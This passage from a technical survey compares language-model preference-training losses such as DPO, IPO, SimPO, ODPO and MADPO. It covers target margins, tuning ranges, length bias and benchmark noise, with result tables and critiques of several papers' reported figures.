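where r_w and r_l are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. With β = 0.1, it pushes the chosen response up until it has gained 10 nats and the rejected one down until it has lost 10. (The printed formula includes β twice, which would make these figures 100 nats.) The older method it modifies, APO-zero, uses sigmoids in place of the hinges.

After three epochs, GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' answers with those of text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, on the first version of AlpacaEval:

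| Method | Win rate | Length-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 32.9% | 16.4% |
| DPO | 34.4% | 15.0% |
| DPO with a hinge | 34.6% | 16.4% |
| APO-zero | 34.0% | 15.7% |
| APO-hinge-zero | 36.0% | 17.1% |

The hinge losses raised win rates by 0.2 to 2.0 points, but each win rate had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so chance could account for all of the gains. After correction for length, DPO with a hinge loss scored no better than the model before training.

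Yao and colleagues attribute the gains to pairs dropping out of training once they reach the target. They suggest that easy pairs often favour the longer answer and reach the target early, leaving the model to learn something other than length from the harder pairs. But they also observed that the log-ratios rarely passed the target, even late in training. If so, few pairs dropped out, and any benefit must come from the hinge loss's constant slope below the target. Raising β to 1 or more, which lowers the target, made so many pairs drop out that training stalled.

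### Tuning can erase the difference

Meng and colleagues tuned every method, but not over equally useful ranges. They tried three values of β for DPO (0.01, 0.05 and 0.1) and four values of τ for IPO, which correspond to target margins of 50, 5, 1 and 0.5 nats. For SimPO, they tried two values of β and six of γ. Each method also had four candidate learning rates, so a full search would cover 12 combinations for DPO and 48 for SimPO.

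Picking the best of more runs raises the reported score even when all the settings are equally good. If each score had an independent random error of 1.3 points, the best of 48 runs would exceed the best of 12 by about 0.8 points on average. That is small compared with SimPO's lead over DPO, but not with RePO's lead over SimPO.

The limits of the search probably mattered more than its size. Gorbatovski and colleagues, whose summarization results appeared earlier, searched much lower values of β and found that the best settings varied enormously between tasks:

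| Task | Model | Best β for DPO | Best target for IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.05 | 100 nats |
| Chat | Llama 3.2 3B | 0.01 | 500 nats |
| Chat | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.003 | 500 nats |
| Chat | Mistral 7B | 0.005 | 500 nats |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1 | 10 nats |
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.05 | 100 nats |

IPO's best target for chat was 500 nats, ten times the highest target in the SimPO study, even though that study also used UltraFeedback. With this target, IPO caught up with the other methods that compare the two responses directly (DPO, SimPO and ORPO). On Llama 3.1 8B, all four scored between 19.0% and 21.5% on Arena-Hard, with intervals of about two points either way. On Mistral 7B, IPO had the highest length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2.

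On these chat benchmarks, IPO seems to do well when its target is too high to matter, so this result shouldn't count as a success for finite targets. At a margin of 100 nats, the slope of an IPO loss with a 500-nat target is still 80% of its initial value. Few pairs are likely to get near the target in one epoch, so the loss is almost linear over the margins they reach and does little to limit them.

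The mathematics results are more informative about a target that could restrict training. Qwen2.5 7B did best with a 10-nat target, and the researchers checked its answers automatically, without a judge. Averaged over six benchmarks, the success rate was 30.2% for DPO, 30.0% for IPO and 28.9% for SimPO, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4 points. A finite target made no visible difference here, and SimPO scored lowest despite its advantage on chat.

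Such thorough tuning takes a lot of compute, which helps explain why narrower searches are common. Gorbatovski and colleagues used about 651 GPU-days across all their experiments.

### Summed or averaged log-probabilities

The IPO scores also depend on whether the code sums or averages log-probabilities. When Hugging Face compared DPO, IPO and KTO (which learns from individually rated responses) in early 2024, IPO at first did badly with TRL code that summed them. After the developers changed the code to average them and repeated the runs, IPO scored about the same as DPO.

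Gorbatovski and colleagues found that IPO matched DPO when using log-probabilities summed over tokens, so IPO doesn't need averaging to match DPO. The SimPO study's printed formula for IPO also uses sums, but its code was based on Hugging Face's alignment handbook, which relies on the TRL library. If the version of TRL it used averaged over tokens, the target margins were 0.5 to 50 nats per token, not per response.

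*RainbowPO* also used TRL for its component study, which changed one part of DPO at a time. Each run trained Llama 3 8B Instruct for three epochs on the model's own responses, labeled by ArmoRM. If TRL's default applied, switching to IPO's squared loss also replaced summed token log-probabilities with averages, so that test changed two things at once.

### Judges and random error

Zhao and colleagues had two judges score every model on the AlpacaEval 2 questions. The changes relative to DPO, in percentage points, were:

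| Change to DPO | GPT-4 Turbo, length-corrected | GPT-4 Turbo, raw | Llama 3 70B, length-corrected | Llama 3 70B, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | −2.4 | −3.2 | +0.4 | −1.6 |
| Shift | −0.2 | −2.4 | +1.2 | −1.6 |
| Length normalization | +2.4 | +0.1 | +3.6 | +1.0 |

On average, the squared loss lowered the score by 1.7 points and the shift lowered it by 0.7, while length normalization raised it by 1.8. The paper reports 1.2 for the squared loss, which doesn't match its columns. The judges disagree about whether the squared loss helps after correcting for length, and each matches human verdicts only about two thirds of the time. The raw win rates have a standard error of about 1.5 points, so length normalization is the only one of these changes with reasonably consistent support.

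Answer length can change which method scores best. In the SimPO study, SimPO and DPO trained with ArmoRM labels had the same raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2, 47.5%. SimPO led by 5.5 points only after the length correction, because its answers were shorter. Arena-Hard has no such correction, and the method that scored best there with Mistral 7B Instruct wrote answers on AlpacaEval 2 that were about 50% longer than SimPO's.

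Random error in training is harder to judge, because the error ranges on these benchmarks mainly reflect the choice of questions, not how much scores would change if the model were retrained. Comparing studies gives a rough idea of its size. For DPO on Mistral 7B Instruct, Meng and colleagues report 26.8% and Wu and colleagues report 20.3%, with nominally the same setup. IPO's score on Llama 3 with ArmoRM labels is 46.8% in one study and 40.6% in the other. Both gaps are larger than any lead RePO has over SimPO. On Mistral, SimPO's score in its own paper (32.1%) is higher than RePO's (30.4%).

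Fewer results come from real users' votes. After training with SimPO, a Gemma 2 9B model rose from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous models. This is good evidence that the training improved the model, but the leaderboard has no DPO version to compare it with, so the result doesn't show which loss is better.

### Higher chat scores can come with weaker mathematics

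A benchmark for chat covers only part of what a model can do. Meng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with SimPO at three learning rates and also tested it on GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (general knowledge):

| Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.0% | 78.5% | 61.7% |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8% | 77.9% | 62.6% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
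| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 53.7% | 57.4% | 54.9% |

Changing the learning rate moved the chat score by 15 points, far more than changing the loss function usually did. The setting with the best chat score, which anyone tuning on AlpacaEval 2 alone would have chosen, lost 21 points on mathematics. But on Gemma 2 9B, the learning rate hardly mattered, and mathematics scores stayed close to the original model's.

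Results are mixed on whether a target margin protects existing abilities. After training Llama 3 8B Instruct on the first set of labels, GSM8K accuracy fell from 69% to 58% with IPO, which has a target margin, and to 50% with DPO, which doesn't. On the Llama 3 base model, it fell from 46% to 23% with IPO and to 39% with DPO. On the first set of labels, accuracy was 66% with RePO and 51% with SimPO, but SimPO did slightly better with ArmoRM labels. With SLiC, accuracy stayed close to or above its starting level in all four of the original setups. Meng and colleagues attribute this to the supervised loss in methods like SLiC, not to the hinge.

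### What open recipes use

The published recipes for Tülu 3 and OLMo use length-normalized DPO, which has neither a target margin nor a shift. The Tülu 3 team chose it after comparing it with ordinary DPO, SimPO and a reinforcement learning method on an early version of the model. It had the best average score across tests that included mathematics and knowledge as well as chat. The team trained for only one epoch, which also limits the margins.

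## Should every pair have the same target?

With one label per pair, IPO sets the same target margin for every pair, however strong the preference. Suppose two pairs have true scaled reward gaps of 0.2 and 3. Under Bradley–Terry, 55% of people prefer the better response in the first pair and 95% do in the second. IPO's target is z = 1 for both, which is five times the true gap in the first pair and a third of it in the second. With β = 0.1, the right margins are 2 and 30 nats, but IPO's target is 10 nats for both.

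The mismatch is milder until the model memorizes individual labels, because conflicting labels hold IPO's margins to about 1 nat and 9 nats.

One way to vary the target is to put a different shift inside the logistic loss for each pair. Another is to regress the margin on a measured reward gap. The table compares them on the two example pairs, assuming that someone has measured both gaps exactly and that each pair has one label:

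| Loss | Initial push, near-tie | Initial push, clear pair | Best z, near-tie | Best z, clear pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.50 | 0.50 | infinite | infinite |
| Squared (IPO) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Logistic, shifted by the gap | 0.55 | 0.95 | infinite | infinite |
| Logistic, shifted by the log of the gap | 0.17 | 0.75 | infinite | infinite |
| Squared, regressed on the gap | 0.4 | 6 | 0.2 | 3 |

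Only regression gives each pair its own finite target. A shift only changes how hard training pushes on a pair, and for how long.

### A different shift for each pair

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, proposed the loss

−log σ(z − Δ), with Δ = α · f(score of y_w − score of y_l)

The method, ODPO, takes its scores from a classifier or from human ratings. In the main experiments α is 1 and f is the logarithm, so the offset Δ is negative when the score gap g is below 1. The loss becomes log(1 + g·e⁻ᶻ), and the push on a pair at the start of training is g/(1 + g). The gap therefore acts much like a weight, and pairs with nearly equal scores have almost no effect on training.

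In the experiment on film reviews, scores ran from 0 to 2. The largest initial push was 0.67, compared with 0.50 for DPO, while a pair with a gap of 0.01 got a push of only 0.01. ODPO therefore mostly relaxed DPO on near-ties there, although Amini and colleagues describe it as requiring extra separation. Their ablation fits this reading. GPT-2 Large reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4 with the log offset, but needed a divergence of about 1 to reach the same reward when the offset was the raw gap, which is never negative.

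The experiments compared the methods by training at many values of β and finding which runs gave the best reward for a given KL divergence. On film reviews, all of the best runs used ODPO when there were 5,000 or 10,000 pairs, and 66% did when there were 7,500. In a second task, GPT-Neo 2.7B was trained to write less toxic text. ODPO cut toxicity almost in half with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while DPO barely reduced it, but DPO nearly caught up with 10,000 pairs. On TL;DR, GPT-J 6B trained with ODPO beat the DPO version in 48% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the sampling temperature. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so only the 62% is clearly above chance.

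A shift can also count the strength of a preference twice. If many people label the clear pair, their disagreement already puts DPO's optimum at z = 3, and adding a shift of 3 to every label moves it to 5.9.

### Shifts from the model's own margins

ODPO needs scores. Two later methods, γ-PO and AMaPO, compute the shift from the margins of the model being trained, and they disagree about which pairs should get the larger one. (SA-DPO, described earlier, uses the distance between the responses.)

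Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, give larger shifts to pairs that the model already separates clearly. Write u for the model's current scaled margin, as SimPO or DPO defines it. At each step, γ-PO chooses the shifts γᵢ in a batch to minimize

average of −log σ(uᵢ − γᵢ) + τ × KL(each pair's share of the total shift ‖ equal shares)

The printed formula has the wrong sign on the penalty. Lowering a shift reduces the first term most where u is small, so ambiguous pairs get smaller shifts. The reasoning is that ambiguous pairs are more likely to be mislabeled.

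AMaPO does the reverse. Deng, Feng and Lei (2025), in *AMaPO*, argue that training wastes effort on pairs the model already ranks correctly. Let μ and s be the mean and standard deviation of u in the batch. The loss is −log σ(u − shift), where

a = max(0, μ(μ − u)/s), and the shift is β·eᵃ if a > 0 and 0 otherwise

This shift jumps at the batch average. Suppose the average is u = 1 and β = 3, which is about the best value on Llama 3. A pair just above the average gets no shift and a push of 0.27, while a pair just below it gets a shift of 3 and a push of 0.88. Because the cutoff is the average rather than zero, many pairs get a shift even when the model ranks the whole batch correctly. If the average is negative, the better-ranked pairs get the shift instead.

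Both studies applied their rule to SimPO. The figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Rule | Starting model | DPO | IPO | SimPO | SimPO with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ-PO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 46.8% | 38.3% | 54.3% | 55.4% |
| γ-PO | Mistral 7B Instruct | 22.5% | 24.0% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| γ-PO | Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 67.8% | 61.3% | 70.9% | 72.0% |
| γ-PO | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 32.3% | 25.1% | 33.3% | 39.0% |
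| AMaPO | Llama 3 8B, base | 18.2% | 14.4% | 22.0% | 26.4% |
| AMaPO | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3% | 35.6% | 44.7% | 46.1% |
| AMaPO | Mistral 7B, base | 15.1% | 11.8% | 21.5% | 24.3% |
| AMaPO | Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8% | 20.3% | 32.1% | 34.5% |

Opposite rules for setting each pair's target both beat a fixed shift in every row, so it is hard to credit either theory of which pairs matter. The AMaPO comparison is also weaker than it looks, because its DPO, IPO and SimPO scores exactly match those in the SimPO paper and so probably come from there rather than from new runs.

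Deng and colleagues removed parts of their rule one at a time. Without the adaptive part, the score on the Llama 3 base model fell from 26.3% to 20.7%, below SimPO's score. On the instruction-tuned model, it rose from 46.1% to 47.2%.

They also tested ranking on four sets of UltraFeedback pairs. When both prompts and responses came from a new distribution, the Mistral base model ranked 83% of pairs correctly with AMaPO, 76% with SimPO and 67% with DPO. On the Llama 3 base model, AMaPO and SimPO were nearly equal, at about 77% and 76%. On RM-Bench, a test of subtle preferences, AMaPO led SimPO by 0.6 to 1.7 points. In RM-Bench's hard pairs, the better response has the worse style, and every method scored below 26% on them, far worse than guessing.

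γ-PO is meant to resist wrong labels, but a shift has little effect on the pairs where it would matter most. If the model ranks a mislabelled pair at u = −3, lowering its shift from 1 to 0 reduces the push only from 0.98 to 0.95. Sun and colleagues flipped some of the labels for Mistral and averaged three benchmark scores. γ-PO's lead over SimPO was 2.1 points with the original labels, 1.4 with 10% flipped and 1.6 with 20% flipped. It helped about as much with clean labels as with noisy ones.

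Giving every pair the same target did nearly as well in some cases. The study included label smoothing, which sets one finite target for all pairs and, as printed in the paper, has the same formula as cDPO. On Llama 3, DPO with label smoothing and DPO with γ-PO's shifts both averaged 42.0%. On Gemma 2, γ-PO scored three points higher.

### Regressing on a measured gap

The distillation method of Fisch and colleagues, introduced earlier, takes its targets from a reward model's scores r̂. For any two responses to a prompt, the loss is

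(r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂) − z)²

where z is the scaled margin of y₁ over y₂. Nobody has to label the pairs, so their number can be as large as the supply of prompts and responses. The researchers compute the rewards once, before training, and the rest of the procedure is almost the same as DPO. They prove that if the pairs cover every possible response, the exact minimizer is the KL-regularized optimum for that reward model, whether or not Bradley–Terry holds.

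The target is finite because a reward model's outputs are finite, but it has no fixed upper limit. If the rewards for two responses differ by 30, the target at β = 0.1 is 300 nats.

*REBEL* (2024) uses the same squared loss online. It collects new data in each round and fits the model to relative rewards by regression, without the extra networks or clipping that policy-gradient methods rely on. The paper reports that this matches and sometimes beats more complex methods on language modelling and image generation. If each round measures its margins from the previous round's model, the targets add up. With a target of z = 3 in each round, the clear pair would reach z = 30 after ten rounds, unless the reward includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

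### What a wrong reward does to the target

With regression, an error in the reward gap becomes an error in the target margin. If the reward model gives the near-tie a gap of 0.7 instead of 0.2, the target is 7 nats instead of 2. The same error would not affect a method that uses the reward model only to choose the winner, because the gap still has the right sign.

When the sign is wrong, however, regression can do less damage. Suppose the reward model scores the near-tie at −0.3. Regression's target is then 3 nats in the wrong direction, while the target for IPO trained on the reward model's preference is 10. Errors in the size of the score are most harmful where the reward model is confidently wrong, for instance on a response much longer than any in its training data. For shift methods such as ODPO, a wrong score only changes how much emphasis a pair gets.

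Fisch and colleagues acknowledge that a poor reward model leads to a poor language model. Their remedy is pessimism, which means maximizing the improvement over the reference model as measured by the least favourable reward model in a set. In practice, they fit the language model to the closest reward model in the set and add a penalty, KL(reference model ‖ trained model). If the set is too small, it may contain no good reward model. If it is too varied, at least one reward model rates any given change as worse, so training barely changes the language model.

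They tested this on TL;DR with a small PaLM 2 model. They relabelled the data with a reward model, which they also used later as the judge. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs, varying the share of pairs in which the longer summary won from 20% to 80%. Unlike the planted-cue experiments described earlier, this one included IPO.

Distillation, especially the pessimistic kind, did significantly better than DPO and IPO when the data had a length bias, and about the same when it did not. The researchers trained the ensemble's five reward models on subsets with different length preferences, so they had to know that length was the feature to guard against. This advantage would be hard to reproduce with an unknown bias.

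### Weighting pairs by an estimated gap

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, keeps the DPO loss and multiplies it by a weight. Let g be a reward model's gap between the chosen and the rejected response. The weight is

w = σ(c·g) / σ(g) if g > −τ, and 1 otherwise

The coefficient c is above 1 when the gap g is smaller than τ and below 1 when it is larger. If people's labels follow Bradley–Terry and the reward model is right, the optimum is z = c·g. With c = 4, the near-tie's target rises from 0.2 to 0.8. This method, called MADPO, therefore strengthens the weak preferences that ODPO plays down.

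This target exists only where labels conflict. On a pair with one label, multiplying the logistic loss by a constant leaves its minimum at infinity. The cap on the weight prevents exploding gradients when a label contradicts a large gap, but it also undoes most of the intended damping of clear pairs, because it gives the minority's labels their full weight of 1. By the paper's own formulas, a pair with g = 8 and c = 0.5 should settle at z = 4, but it actually settles near 8.

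Rho trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on TL;DR and had a language model judge summaries of 1,000 held-out posts. Across sampling temperatures, MADPO led IPO by 65 to 68 points in net win rate (wins minus losses), DPO by 31 to 35, and β-DPO, which adjusts β for each batch, by 2 to 11.

The lead over IPO is probably due more to tuning than to IPO's uniform target. The search covered only β = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, so IPO's target was at most 50 nats. Gorbatovski and colleagues, using a smaller model on the same task, found that IPO did best with a target of 100 nats, where it roughly matched DPO.

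An ablation compared each model with the untrained Qwen model. The net win rate was 80% to 83% with only small gaps strengthened, 48% to 52% with only large gaps damped, and 42% to 45% with ordinary DPO. Most of the benefit thus came from training for a larger margin. Adding damping to the strengthened version raised the net win rate by 5.2 points when the model always picked its most likely token, a borderline result with 1,000 posts, and made no clear difference otherwise.

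Another possible explanation is that MADPO works largely by ignoring labels that contradict the reward model's ranking. If the reward model's gap is 1 and c is 4, a label that matches the ranking gets a weight of 1.34, and a label that contradicts it gets 0.07. This could matter a great deal on TL;DR, where many labels are contested.

It also makes the method depend on the reward model being right. Rho proves a bound on how much reward-model error can change the loss, but part of that bound grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. One stress test used a gap of τ = 7, which requires rewards that reach at least 3.5 in absolute value and makes the constant in the bound more than a million.

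### Asking which preference is stronger

People often give inconsistent numerical scores even when they agree on the better response. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* therefore asks annotators to compare two preference pairs and say which preference is stronger. The loss on each comparison is

−log σ(z of the stronger pair − clipped z of the weaker pair)

The shift is the weaker pair's margin, computed with a slowly updated copy of the model. No gradient flows through the shift, because the model could otherwise lower the loss by reversing the weaker preference. In early versions the margins grew without limit and training became unstable, so the researchers clipped the shift to between 0 and 10. This caps the shift at 100 nats for β = 0.1, but the stronger pair's margin stays unbounded.

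In the paper's generalization bound, each of the n pairs has its own margin mᵢ. For a linear scorer, with Λ and R as before and with probability at least 1 − δ,

share of new pairs ranked wrongly ≤ average of −log σ(zᵢ − mᵢ) / log 2 + (2ΛR/n) · √(Σ 1/mᵢ²) + √(2 log(2/δ)/n)

When every mᵢ is the same, the middle term reduces to the complexity term of the uniform bound. When the margins differ, the smallest ones dominate the middle term. For example, with 10,000 pairs and ΛR = 10, the term is 20% if every margin is 1. Changing one margin to 0.01 raises it to 28%, and changing 100 of them raises it to 201%, so small margins on 1% of the pairs are enough to make the bound vacuous.

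The proof replaces the count of errors with a ramp that falls from 1 to 0 as the score rises from zero to mᵢ. When mᵢ is tiny, the ramp is very steep, so a tiny change in the weights can turn that pair from a full error into none. Giving near-ties small margins, as intuition suggests, therefore makes this term worse. Larger margins make the first term worse, because a pair that only just reaches its margin counts as a whole error in that term.

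The method violates the bound's assumptions because the margins change during training, clipping allows them to be zero, and each preference appears in several comparisons.

### Better ranking, weaker writing

The main experiment trained Llama 3.2 3B on UltraFeedback, using the dataset's scores to decide which preferences were stronger. One version compared randomly chosen pairs. Another, called iterative, compared every preference with two weaker ones, so weak preferences appeared more often. Results are averages over six runs. Ranking is presumably by implicit reward, and the win rate is against DPO, judged by a reward model:

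| Method | Ranking accuracy on new pairs | Win rate against DPO | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2% | – | 11.7% |
| Fixed shift of 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Shift equal to the score gap | 71.9% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Weight equal to the score gap | 72.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Compared preferences, iterative | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% |
| Compared preferences, random | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% |

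The iterative version ranked far more pairs correctly than the random version, but its responses won less often. It was more accurate on pairs with weak preferences and less accurate on pairs with strong ones. The researchers suspect that it overfitted to noisy pairs that were nearly tied. With Llama 3.1 8B, the iterative version also had higher accuracy (82% versus 71%) but a lower win rate (56% versus 63%).

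GPT-4.1 could also supply the comparisons. With 5,000 preferences, its choices matched the order of the dataset's scores 75% of the time. The random version then beat DPO in 62% of comparisons, versus 57% for the score-gap shift, although ranking accuracy was no better than DPO's.

The paper also reports a 17-point advantage over the score-gap shift with 7,500 preferences, but that figure is unfair to the score-gap shift because the winning runs used four or eight comparisons per preference, and so took several times as many training steps. With one comparison per preference, the win rates were 55% and 57%, below the score-gap shift's 60%.

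### Adaptation or extra information?

Methods that vary the target usually also add information about the strength of preferences, so an improvement could come from either change. The preceding table partly separates the two. A shift equal to the score gap did better than a fixed shift, which uses no scores, and better than a weight, which uses the scores without any shift, so the combination seems to matter. But the study didn't match the average size of the fixed and score-based shifts. The order also reversed after a second epoch, with win rates of 59.5% for the weight, 57.6% for the fixed shift and 56.1% for the score-based shift.

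As a more direct control, the researchers decided by coin flip which preference was stronger. The shifts still varied from pair to pair but carried no information. Win rates fell for both the iterative and the random version, so variation alone didn't account for their gains in writing. The iterative version's ranking accuracy rose slightly, so its lead in ranking came from the choice of pairs.

γ-PO and AMaPO point the other way, since they improve on SimPO without any outside scores in the loss. Those gains are small in most rows, and each method also adds settings or steps that SimPO doesn't have.

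Among methods with finite targets, the comparison of reward distillation with IPO comes closest to isolating the effect of adapting the target to each pair. Both use a squared loss, and the reward model used for distillation was trained on the same preference pairs, so it added no new labels. On data without a length bias, the two methods performed about equally well.
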